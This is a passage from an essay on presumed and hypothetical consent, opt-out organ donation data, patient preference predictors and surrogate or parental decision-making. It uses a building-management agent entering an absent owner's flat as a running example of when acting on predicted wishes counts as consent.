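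Under section 679, the company may disregard the owner's refusal if she would otherwise fail to perform in time a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest. Repairing a gas pipe that could blow up the building would probably qualify. A damp patch on one neighbour's ceiling is a less clear case. These rules also do not protect someone who knowingly treats another person's affairs as their own. An agent that rented the empty flat to holidaymakers in this way could not defend itself by saying that the owner likes extra income.

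These rules give the company a financial reason to find out what residents want, because it bears much of the cost of ignoring signs of refusal. An agent that only tries to finish repairs has no such reason unless its designers penalize it for ignoring those signs.

### Research on patients who cannot answer

Emergency research is harder to justify, because researchers want to learn something that will help other patients. Suppose a team wants to test a drug for cardiac arrest that paramedics must inject within minutes. The patients are unconscious, some may get a placebo, and nobody knows whether the drug works. Since 1996, a US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed such trials. The Food and Drug Administration called it a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996).

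The eCFR's current *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires an ethics committee to approve the trial with the agreement of a doctor who is not otherwise involved. The subjects must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies, and it must not be feasible without the exception. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify likely subjects in advance. The building agent would fail this last condition because it has a list of every owner and could have asked them all before any pipe burst.

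Researchers must still commit to trying to reach a legally authorised representative while the treatment could work and, if feasible, to asking for consent. If no representative is reasonably available, they try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible, and the patient can leave it without penalty.

The regulation adds two steps that ordinary emergency treatment does not need. Before the trial, researchers or the ethics committee consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its subjects will come. They also publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and the results and demographic make-up of the participants afterward. Consultation can show how people in the area feel about the trial and reveal objections the researchers had not thought of.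 It is not consent, because the regulation does not require the community to agree, and even if everyone at a public meeting agreed, they could not waive the rights of someone who stayed home and later collapsed. The regulation also does not require researchers to keep a list of people who object.

*Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that the rule ended a moratorium that had stopped nearly all resuscitation research for almost four years, though researchers then used the exception infrequently. Stopping the research also had a drawback, since doctors went on using treatments that nobody had properly tested.

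### "She would have agreed anyway"

German medical law distinguishes presumed consent from hypothetical consent. Presumed consent, under section 630d, applies when a doctor cannot ask the patient in time. Hypothetical consent, under section 630h, is a defence for a doctor who could have informed the patient properly but did not. The doctor may argue that the patient would have consented even if properly informed.

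Suppose a surgeon recommends a knee operation without mentioning that physiotherapy is an established alternative with much lower risks. The patient agrees, the operation leaves her with a limp, and she sues. Section 630e required the surgeon to tell her about physiotherapy, so her consent was not properly informed. The surgeon replies that the patient was in pain, wanted quick results and would have chosen the operation anyway.

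The obvious criticism is that this defence rewards not asking. A surgeon who doesn't mention the alternative avoids the risk that the patient will refuse the operation, and can still argue in court that the patient would have agreed to it. By the time she sues, the patient knows how the operation turned out, so even her own account of what she would have chosen is open to doubt.

The defence makes more sense as a rule about compensation. If the patient would have had the same operation anyway, the missing information did not cause her limp, so there is a case for not making the surgeon pay for it. But the surgeon still denied her an informed decision, and the defence cannot restore what Enoch calls her sovereignty.

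Like the surgeon, an agent that expects a yes has an incentive not to ask, because asking only adds delay and the risk of a no. So an agent that could have reached the owner should not be excused later because its prediction was good. An agent should be able to rely on presumed consent only if it records whom it tried to contact, when, and why it could not wait.

### Silence and organ donation

Opt-out organ donation laws presume consent in a very different situation. An adult who dies without recording a decision generally counts as willing to donate. The state had years to ask, and the donation has no medical benefit for the donor. Often the only evidence of the donor's wishes is that they did not register a decision.

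The UK government's *The New Approach to Organ and Tissue Donation in England* argued that the vast majority of people say they would donate but far fewer record it. If that is right, an opt-in rule frustrates more people's wishes than an opt-out rule. Let p be the share of people who recorded no decision but would want to donate, out of all who recorded no decision. Opt-out goes against the wishes of the other 1 − p, and opt-in goes against the wishes of p. If both mistakes are equally bad, opt-out does better when p is above a half. If taking organs from an unwilling person is three times as bad as failing to take them from a willing one, opt-out does better only when p is above three quarters.

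The Netherlands has some evidence about p. From 2020 the government wrote to the seven million adults who had not registered a choice. It wrote up to three times, and anyone who did not answer went on the register as having "no objection", which the law treats as a yes. Jansen, Williment and colleagues (2022), in *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*, give the results:

| Entry in the Dutch register | January 2020 | August 2021 |
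|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.8 million | 4.8 million |
| No | 2.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Relatives or a named person decide | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |
| No answer | 7 million | 3.3 million |

Of the 3.7 million added answers, about 54 per cent were refusals and 27 per cent were agreements. Treating silence as a yes in January 2020 would therefore have been wrong for roughly two million people. The figures are net changes, so they include some people who changed an earlier answer. The letters also arrived during the pandemic, which may have made people more cautious, and the 3.3 million who never replied may differ from those who did. Even so, it is hard to assume from these figures that most silent people are willing.

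Relatives often do not treat silence as consent either. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024) reports that families in England are no longer meant to decide, only to support the decision their relative made. In practice they can override both presumed consent and a registered yes. West Midlands News reports that families agree in 90 per cent of cases when the relative had registered, and in fewer than half when they don't know what the relative wanted. Some families who decline may know that the person objected, while others may be unwilling themselves, and the rates do not distinguish between them.

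The change of default does not seem to have produced the donors its supporters hoped for. Wales switched in 2015. Jansen and colleagues' 2022 paper cites a comparison in which, after three years, consent was twice as likely in Wales as in England, and Welsh donors had risen from 18.0 to 28.9 per million people. But McLaughlin and Mays, looking at a longer period, conclude that consent rates have not yet increased in either country.

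England switched to opt-out organ donation, or deemed consent, in May 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, found that the share of approached families who agreed fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025. There were 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. The law probably did not cause the fall. It took effect during the pandemic, public opinion of the health service has since dropped sharply, and NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), which runs the donor register, reported that the pool of potential donors was 18 per cent smaller than before the pandemic. A government-commissioned evaluation also concluded that deemed consent was unlikely to be the cause.

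Results may differ between countries because relatives have more power in some than in others. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) compared 94 countries and found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where the authorities enforced them strictly and limited the family's veto. Weaker laws were associated with little change or a fall. The laws associated with more donation therefore also give relatives the least chance to correct a mistaken presumption of consent.

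### Making everyone choose

The main alternative to interpreting silence is mandated choice, which requires every adult to state a decision. People who say yes under such a rule have actually consented, as long as they understood the question and were free to refuse. The Dutch system comes close, but it still counts the silence of 3.3 million people as a yes. A strict version of mandated choice would record no permission for anyone who had not answered.

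Mandated choice may not yield more organs. Chan and colleagues note evidence that it is no better than opt-in at raising registrations. In the Netherlands, the share of potential donors who had registered a refusal rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2025, while the overall consent rate stayed at about 35 per cent. This may disappoint a health minister, but if the aim is to respect what people want, the two million new refusals are a success because doctors now know about them.

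Asking everyone also costs money, and the answers can go out of date. The Dutch spent €24 million on the letters alone. McLaughlin and Mays recommend regularly reminding people to keep their recorded decisions current and giving those decisions greater legal force.

Asking takes little effort in a block of forty flats, so the agent could repeat its question about leaks every year and offer "ask my sister" as a third answer. It should not treat a missing reply as approval. If an owner never answers and her pipe bursts while she is away, the agent still has to check all six conditions.

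## Predicting what a particular person would agree to

Presuming the owner's consent requires evidence of what she wants, and the agent that manages the flats may have plenty in her messages, repair requests and door records. It is harder to infer from those records what she would want done about a leak tonight. AI researchers have studied how to infer people's goals from what they do. For patients who can no longer speak for themselves, medical researchers have designed preference predictors, which are statistical or AI models that estimate what a particular person would choose.

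### From choices to a probability

The standard method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what serves their goals. Let θ stand for a person's goals and Q_θ(s, a) for how well action a serves those goals in situation s. The probability that the person chooses a is then

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q_θ(s, b))

where the sum runs over every option b open to the person. The number β says how reliably people pick what suits them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

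The agent starts with a guess P(θ) about which goals are likely and updates it by Bayes' rule after watching some choices:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

The probability that she prefers an act to no act is the total probability of all the goals on which the act scores higher.

Suppose the agent considers two descriptions of the owner equally likely. If she mostly worries about damp, letting a plumber in while she is away is 2 points better for her than waiting. If she mostly cares about privacy, it is 1 point worse. With β = 1, an owner worried about damp says yes 88 per cent of the time, and one who cares about privacy says yes 27 per cent of the time. The agent has asked her twice before and she said yes both times, so the probability that she prefers having the plumber in is 91 per cent.

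With β = 0.2, the same two answers give only 64 per cent. The right value of β cannot be determined from her choices alone, because doubling β and halving every Q leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. An owner who cares a little and chooses consistently looks just like one who cares a lot and chooses erratically. This is a problem for a harm limit, which depends on how much she minds.

A third description is harder to rule out. The owner may worry about damp but hate people coming in without asking her. She would also have said yes both times, so her answers don't show whether she would mind the agent entering unasked, and two hundred more yeses wouldn't either. The agent needs evidence about unasked entry itself, such as how she reacted when a caretaker once let himself in.

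### The unbroken vase

People also leave evidence of what they want in the way they arrange their surroundings. Rohin Shah and colleagues used this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their main example, a robot has to cross a room, and the shortest path goes through a vase that nobody has told the robot to protect. But someone has been living in the room and the vase is still standing, so that person has probably been walking round it.

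Their algorithm treats the present state of the room as the result of the person's past choices. For each set of goals θ the person might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would leave the room as the robot finds it. An intact vase is more likely if the person cares about vases, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase. In small simulated worlds, this stopped a robot from causing some side effects that its instructions did not mention.

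The inference depends on what the person could have done. If the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, it would have survived whatever the person wanted, so its survival is no evidence of their preferences. The algorithm also needs a model of how the world works and a rough estimate of how long the person has been acting in it. If the owner moved in yesterday, the agent should conclude very little from the state of her flat.

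Considering every possible past is practical only in tiny worlds. David Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced that step with neural networks in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their method works backwards from an observed state to plausible earlier ones, and let simulated robots learn skills such as balancing from a single example state. Language models have since made it possible to use what people have said and written, which is a much richer source.

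### Predicting from people like the patient

When patients cannot decide and left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, typically a relative, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it.

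In hypothetical scenarios taken from earlier studies, the rule correctly predicted what patients wanted in 78.5 per cent of cases, and their surrogates did so in 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were relatively easy, and surrogates average about 68 per cent across a wider set. Still, the rule used no information about the patients and did as well as surrogates who knew them.

The rule works because many people want the same things. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But the rule is always wrong about the other quarter.

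Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a more detailed model in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions about themselves, their goals for care and the treatments they would want. A statistical model would then learn how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. If a 57-year-old woman with a college education were unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1 per cent chance of recovering her mental abilities, the model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what she would want.

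Much of Rid and Wendler's paper is about how to ask people which treatments they would want. Someone who says yes to gallbladder surgery may be imagining a full recovery, so each scenario would specify how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, what outcomes might follow, how likely they are and how long they would last. Those details can combine in millions of ways, but Rid and Wendler expected to use only 10 to 20 scenarios. Real cases would not always match one of them, and doctors might disagree about which one applied.

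The model would also need information about the patient, often from the same relatives whose judgement it is meant to improve. They may not know how much the patient feared suffering, or may assume the patient was as religious as they are. People who avoid thinking about death may also avoid the survey, although they are the least likely to have left instructions.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people. If a car accident left them unable to decide, 78.9 per cent would want doctors to use a predictor, while 15.2 per cent were opposed. That is too many opponents to ignore, and hospitals could ask people in advance. Someone who agrees in an advance directive to the use of a predictor has consented to the method, although its answer about a particular treatment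 is still a guess.

### What 70 per cent accuracy means

For years nobody had built a machine-learning predictor of this kind. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine in Munich, reported the first test. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants, all over 50, in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

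The team trained three models. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third added personal preferences and values. They tested each model on people whose answers it had not seen in training. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

A useful baseline is to predict that everyone would want to be resuscitated. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* reports that 65.2 per cent of respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey did. The two samples may differ, but if the share is similar, this baseline would be right about 65 per cent of the time. The best model, with all its data about each person, would then be only five or six percentage points more accurate.

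The partners seem to have done worse than that rule. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts their accuracy at around 58 per cent. The hosts also recall that many partners said they didn't know. If the researchers counted those answers as wrong, part of the gap comes from partners admitting uncertainty while the model always had to answer. But the partners probably still knew less than they might have hoped, since people in *I Wish I Knew*, which drew on the same Swiss survey, scored an average of 5.1 out of 11 on their partners' end-of-life preferences.

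Overall accuracy also hides which mistakes a model makes. Suppose that 65 out of 100 patients would want resuscitation and 35 would not. These figures are invented:

| | Yes for everyone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Predicts yes for someone who would refuse | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Predicts no for someone who would accept | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Models A and B are equally accurate. A hospital might prefer A, because a patient could die if the model wrongly predicts a no. An agent deciding whether to enter people's homes has more reason to prefer B. If it acts on every predicted yes, A would lead it to act against a refusal in 28 cases out of 91, and B in 12 out of 59. An agent that must respect a limit for each person therefore needs to know how often a predicted yes is wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

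The models also learned from answers that were often misinformed. Only 9.3 per cent of the Swiss respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers may accurately predict what people would say while they are misinformed. Valid consent requires people to know the relevant facts, so it would be better to predict what each person would say after hearing the real odds.

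No one can check a predictor of patients' preferences directly on the patients it is meant for. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that there is no "ground truth" for what patients want once they have lost capacity. Researchers can instead test the predictor on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, but people change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict.

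The building agent has an easier job because most owners answer most of the time. Before asking an owner about a repair, it could record the answer it expects, then compare it with the one she gives. After a year, it could work out how often it was wrong about ordinary repairs. That record would be a less reliable guide to what she would say about a pipe that bursts at night, and it would not show how she feels about not being asked.

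### A model of one person

Some critics object that population models, however accurate, use the wrong kind of evidence, because a patient's age and sex are not her reasons for wanting or refusing treatment. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed to answer this objection by training a language model on data about the individual patient. The standard of substituted judgment requires whoever decides for a patient to choose as the patient would have.

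In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A population model might find that most women like her would refuse it. The personalised predictor would be a language model further trained on her emails, posts, medical records and perhaps her browsing history. It might conclude that S would want the feeding to continue.

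The model would estimate what her preferences are and how certain and strong they are. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, such as how much say her family should have. That is better than asking only about the treatment, and it addresses the question that could not be answered from the building agent's two yeses. Developers could give more weight to important sources, such as an interview about her medical wishes, by showing them to the model more often during training.

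Earp and colleagues had not built such a system when they proposed it, and they were still working on a detailed prototype by April 2026, when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They cite the Swiss study, which used a somewhat different method, as an encouraging early result. But it supports personalised prediction less than it seems to, because the strongest predictors, according to the *Code & Cure* hosts, were demographic facts such as age and sex, ahead of medical history and personal values.

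They also cite a study by Park and colleagues, who gave a language model transcripts of interviews with people and asked it to predict their answers to surveys. Earp and colleagues put its accuracy at about 85 per cent, but this means that the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the model gets 68 per cent right. This is impressive, since nobody can expect a model to predict people's answers better than they repeat them, but the model still gets many answers about individuals wrong.

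Predicting what patients choose on average is easier than predicting what a particular patient would choose. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, note that earlier work found language models about 70 per cent accurate for average choices, but they considered it unclear whether the models could capture differences between individuals.

Training an agent on patients' responses to dilemmas might improve its predictions, because dilemmas make people choose between things they value, which ordinary emails rarely do. But if researchers tested the agent on only 12 of those patients, getting all of one patient's answers wrong instead of right would lower its score by about eight percentage points. Even a high score would therefore justify a larger study, but not much else.

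### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors face a dilemma. Either the patient's records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they don't.

If S once wrote to her sister that she would want to be kept alive whatever happened, her family can read the message and doesn't need the predictor trained on her writing. Reading the message is also better than relying on the predictor, because training blends the message with everything else she wrote. The family can see that she was joking, or that she wrote it ten years ago after a quarrel, but the predictor's answer doesn't show this.

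If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns in the general text it learned from. If people who order certain takeaways and watch certain films tend to refuse life support, it may predict that S would refuse too. Even if that prediction is correct, it is the population model again, which the personalised version was meant to avoid. It is also misleading, because relatives may hear an answer in S's own style and think it reflects something she believed.

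Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and quote them with their dates and contexts, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would weigh and interpret the statements.

*The Enduring Promise* came out a month before this argument and does not fully answer it. It argues that no method can be certain about an incapacitated patient, so a predictor should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. That is a good reply to critics who demand perfect accuracy, but a predictor could beat every relative on average without showing whether its answer about S came from anything S said. The two sides also disagree about what Park and colleagues' result shows. Marchegiani points out that their model was given the interview when it answered, while the proposed predictor would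 only have been trained on the patient's records and would probably do worse.

The dilemma is strongest against a model that gives an answer without its evidence. It is weaker against inference in general, because evidence often suggests an answer without settling it. The building agent may find that the owner has complained about damp six times, leaves a spare key with a neighbour and lets a cleaner in every Friday. No single fact shows what she would want tonight, but together they suggest that she would want the leak mended. A retriever could find all three facts, but someone would still have to draw the conclusion. Relatives aren't especially good at this, and they may be unreachable at three in the morning.

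An agent can combine the two approaches by first retrieving the evidence, then predicting from it, and recording both the evidence and the prediction. It could also repeat the prediction without the person's records. If the answer stays the same, either she is typical or her records made no difference, and the agent should not present the result as knowledge of her. If it has no relevant evidence about her, it should report that its prediction is only a guess about people in general.

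### Predicting permission itself

Some researchers have tried to predict directly whether a person would give permission. Agents constantly need to decide whether they may pass on a user's address, calendar or contacts, and asking every time would be tedious. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed people about which data they would let an agent share in different situations, then trained a model to predict each person's later decisions. The model was right about 85 per cent of the time, and about 94 per cent when it was confident. Without any of the person's past decisions, it was right about 67 per cent of the time.

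Knowing a person's past decisions improves predictions much more than personal data did in the Swiss study. One likely reason is that people's earlier choices about sharing data closely resemble those the model must predict, while few people have ever decided whether they want resuscitation. Even so, an agent that makes 50 confident predictions a week would get about three wrong, and some of those mistakes would be disclosures that nobody can take back.

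A user who understands this and switches the system on has actually consented to let it decide within the bounds they set, accepting a few errors in exchange for convenience. But their consent covers only their own data. If the agent uses the same model to guess whether a colleague would mind having her messages shared, she has not agreed to the guessing or the sharing.

People may also hand over more than they mean to, because helping to design their own preference agent might lead them to trust it too much. Medical predictors would have the same problem, since they too become personal through the user's part in training them. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in four workshops to train a prototype agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. They concluded that designers must keep users' expectations realistic and decide who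 oversees such an agent and when it should stop acting. A simple safeguard would be to show users some cases the agent got wrong before they give it any authority.

### Wanting something and permitting it

Even a perfect prediction of what someone wants would not establish her consent, because wanting something to happen is different from authorising someone to do it. The owner may want new bathroom tiles and be delighted to find them on her return, but that does not permit the agent to send in a tiler. She might want to choose the tiles herself, wait until she has more money, or keep such decisions for herself.

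Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank a decision expressed in an advance directive above any inferred preference, even a highly accurate one. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a refusal of resuscitation makes a decision that doctors have to respect, as well as giving them information about her preferences. Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put more effort into helping people write directives. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a similar warning from an Italian ethics committee that digital traces cannot automatically count as an expressed wish.

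The ranking seems right, but prediction is still useful. An old directive may not cover what has happened, and many people never write one. In those cases, a good prediction is much better than ignoring what the patient would want, though it should be recorded separately from anything the patient signed.

Preferences can also reflect bad circumstances. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, and Jon Elster compared people who have them to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Enoch's doubts about preferences shaped by injustice apply here, and they raise two problems for a predictor.

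The easier case is when a person has stopped asking for something but still wants it, as may be true of a tenant whose landlord has refused every repair. A good model would account for the fact that complaining takes time and achieves nothing. She would probably stay silent whether or not she minded the damp, so her silence is not evidence either way.

The other problem remains even if the model is right. After ten years, the tenant may really have stopped caring about damp. The formula will then correctly rate a repair as mattering little to her, and an agent that ranks repairs by how much people want them will keep sending the plumber to tenants who expect better. Better data won't correct this, because the objection is to how she came to have the preference, which is real.

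But the agent should not discount every preference that hardship has changed. People who become seriously ill sometimes find that they value a life they once thought they would refuse, and they would rightly object if a doctor dismissed this as adaptation. The tenant's case is different because the landlord caused the change and benefits from it, and because a working bathroom is still possible. The agent can tell her that the repair is now free and ask again. If she cannot answer, the agent should be wary of treating her low expectations as a reason to leave the damp untreated.

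## Proxies for incapacitated adults and for children

Suppose the travelling owner has a car accident and lies in a coma for months. The plumber has gone, but someone must still decide whether to accept the insurer's offer, rebuild the wall or rent out the empty flat. The agent has no authority to decide for her, however well it predicts her answers. In law and medicine, such decisions usually go to a proxy, also called a surrogate.

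### By what standard a proxy decides

People can appoint a proxy in advance, and a court can appoint one for someone who did not. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that, for medical decisions, most American states also set the order in which doctors turn to relatives when the patient named nobody.

These proxies must follow set standards rather than simply their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the order in which the law generally applies them. If the patient left an instruction that covers the situation, the proxy follows it. If not, the proxy uses substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have, based on her past choices and values. If she was never able to decide, or nobody knows what she valued, the proxy chooses what is in her best interests. Practice varies between countries. In the United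 Kingdom, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, legislation combines standards that the usual order keeps separate.

The encyclopedia gives an example in which substituted judgment and best interests conflict. A woman who identifies deeply with her intellect is convinced that life with dementia would be degrading, so she does not want anyone to prolong her life if she develops it. When she does, she stops caring about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music and is still attached to the people around her. Suppose she catches pneumonia and never wrote her wishes down. A proxy using substituted judgment would refuse antibiotics, while a proxy following her best interests, at least as she now is, would accept them. Two proxies who knew everything about her could still disagree about which version of her to follow.

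Ronald Dworkin sided with the earlier woman. He held that someone who can no longer act from conviction has lost her autonomy, so her proxy should follow the wishes she had while she still had it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied that this fails to distinguish the ability to hold values from the ability to work out how to act on them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska held that such a patient's values still matter and that the proxy should help her live by them.

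Jaworska's reply seems right for a patient who still cares about things in this way. It doesn't apply to a patient in a coma, who has no present values that could conflict with her earlier ones. Lawyers first developed substituted judgment for cases of this kind. The owner is also in a coma, so her proxy can follow her past wishes without this conflict.

### How often proxies are right

Researchers have often tested whether relatives know what a patient would want. They usually describe an imagined situation to the patient, such as being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine, and ask whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. Her relative then predicts her answer without having heard it.

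*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than relatives.

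As with preference predictors, a figure like 68 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time, but almost everyone wanted the drug, so a stranger could have done as well. The study therefore also reported kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa for this scenario was only 0.18.

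The same study asked whether the patient would join a randomised trial instead of simply taking the drug. The answers were:

| | Patient would join | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate says yes | 9 | 18 |
| Surrogate says no | 34 | 139 |

Surrogates were right in 148 of the 200 cases (74 per cent). They erred towards caution, keeping out 34 people who would have joined and enrolling 18 who would have refused. But they enrolled only 27 people in total, so two thirds of those they enrolled would have refused. In a scenario with a more complicated trial, surrogates said yes for 100 people, 43 of whom would have refused, and overall agreement was no better than chance. So with proxies too, overall accuracy can hide how often a yes is wrong.

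Relatives deciding for a patient can choose too little treatment or too much. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles on how well relatives understand the wishes of people with dementia. In one of the studies, among families that had done less planning, Black surrogates tended to choose too little treatment and White surrogates too much. Several studies found a more consistent error, with relatives underestimating how much things mattered to the patient. In one of them, relatives underrated the importance of who gives the care, not being a burden and taking part in social activities.

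Across these studies the median accuracy was 71 per cent, and about half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent. The later findings are similar to those of the 2006 review, except on whether discussion helps. Clayton and colleagues identify five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with more accurate predictions. In one, with 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care nearly doubled the odds that the surrogate was right. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, discussion only made surrogates less likely to be unsure, and those who answered were wrong just as often. *I Wish I Knew* reaches the same conclusion from other research.

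These are mostly correlations, and families who talk about death probably differ in other ways from those who don't. In an experiment with 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, some surrogates watched a video of someone with advanced dementia while others only heard a description. All who saw the video predicted the patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of the others. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that relatives who know the patient well sometimes get the answer wrong because they cannot picture the situation.

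Some of the errors these studies count may come from surrogates applying the wrong standard rather than misunderstanding the patient's wishes. For example, a daughter might know that her father would refuse an operation but ask for it anyway because it would be good for him. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found relatives were more accurate when researchers told them to use substituted judgment.

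### Authority that does not depend on accuracy

If a proxy is meant to give the answer the patient would have given, 68 per cent accuracy is poor, and a simple rule based on what most people want can match it. The standard reply is that many patients want their relatives to decide, even though they know relatives make mistakes. Shalowitz and colleagues thought that relying on families seemed consistent with how patients want these decisions made, but they left open whether patients care more about who decides or what is decided. A 2005 review, *Family decision making at end of life*, found a preference for several relatives deciding together over a single surrogate.

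The reply is strongest when the patient appointed the proxy. Suppose the owner signed a document before her trip that put her sister in charge if anything happened to her. She has then actually consented to her sister's deciding, and has exercised what Enoch calls her sovereignty. If her sister honestly misjudges which tiles she would like, the choice is still valid, just as a client is bound by a reasonable deal her lawyer made within his instructions. The owner may have known that a computer would predict her taste better and still preferred her sister, who will have to face her afterwards.

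A relative who becomes proxy through a list in a statute has weaker authority than a proxy the patient chose. Nobody asked the patient, so the relative's authority rests partly on a presumption that most people would choose someone close to them, and partly on his knowing her well. If there is good evidence that he doesn't know her, or that she would not have wanted him as her proxy, he has little authority left.

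A proxy's authority also does not include permission to stop trying to work out what the person would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Most liked the idea of a statistical predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. This is a claim by surrogates about their own powers, and an owner who trusts her sister to work out what she would want has not agreed to let her sister ignore it.

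### Permission, assent and dissent

A young child has no settled will for a proxy to reconstruct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the child may still have what it calls the starting points of a decision. If a girl loves dancing and only one of two treatments would let her continue, her parents should give that a lot of weight. But they are then judging what is good for this particular girl, rather than carrying out a decision she would have made as a competent person, because she has never been one.

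US federal regulations on research with children (eCFR) use "permission" for the parents' agreement and "assent" for the child's own. A child who merely fails to object has not assented. This rule is stricter than the Dutch donor register's, which treats an adult's silence as a yes.

In ordinary medicine a child's wishes count for more as the child matures, but adults may override them. How far adults should override them depends partly on what that involves. A child who hates injections may need one vaccination that is over in a minute, or may need treatment for which nurses would have to hold her down every week for a year. The restraint and distress are harms, and in the second case they might outweigh the treatment's benefits.

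Parents also make decisions that the child will have to live with as an adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". Only adults can exercise some rights, such as choosing whether to have children, but other people can violate those rights long before then. Parents who had a healthy toddler sterilised, for example, would take away her choice to have children as an adult. Feinberg thought adults should hold such rights in trust until the child can use them.

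No parent can follow the idea literally, because every upbringing closes some options. A child who spends ten years at the piano, for example, will probably not become a gymnast. The idea works better as a warning against permanently closing important options when the decision could wait.

In 2004 the paediatrician Douglas Diekema considered when the state should overrule parents who refuse treatment. He proposed asking whether their refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm, compared with the alternative. Asking instead whether they chose what was best would justify interfering in almost every family, since hardly any parental decision is the best possible. Under Diekema's test, parents who decline treatment for a mild rash may be choosing badly but should not be overruled, while parents who refuse insulin for a diabetic child should be. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026)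 write in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that it is generally agreed that parents should be guided or limited by the child's best interests, and usually may not make decisions likely to cause serious harm.

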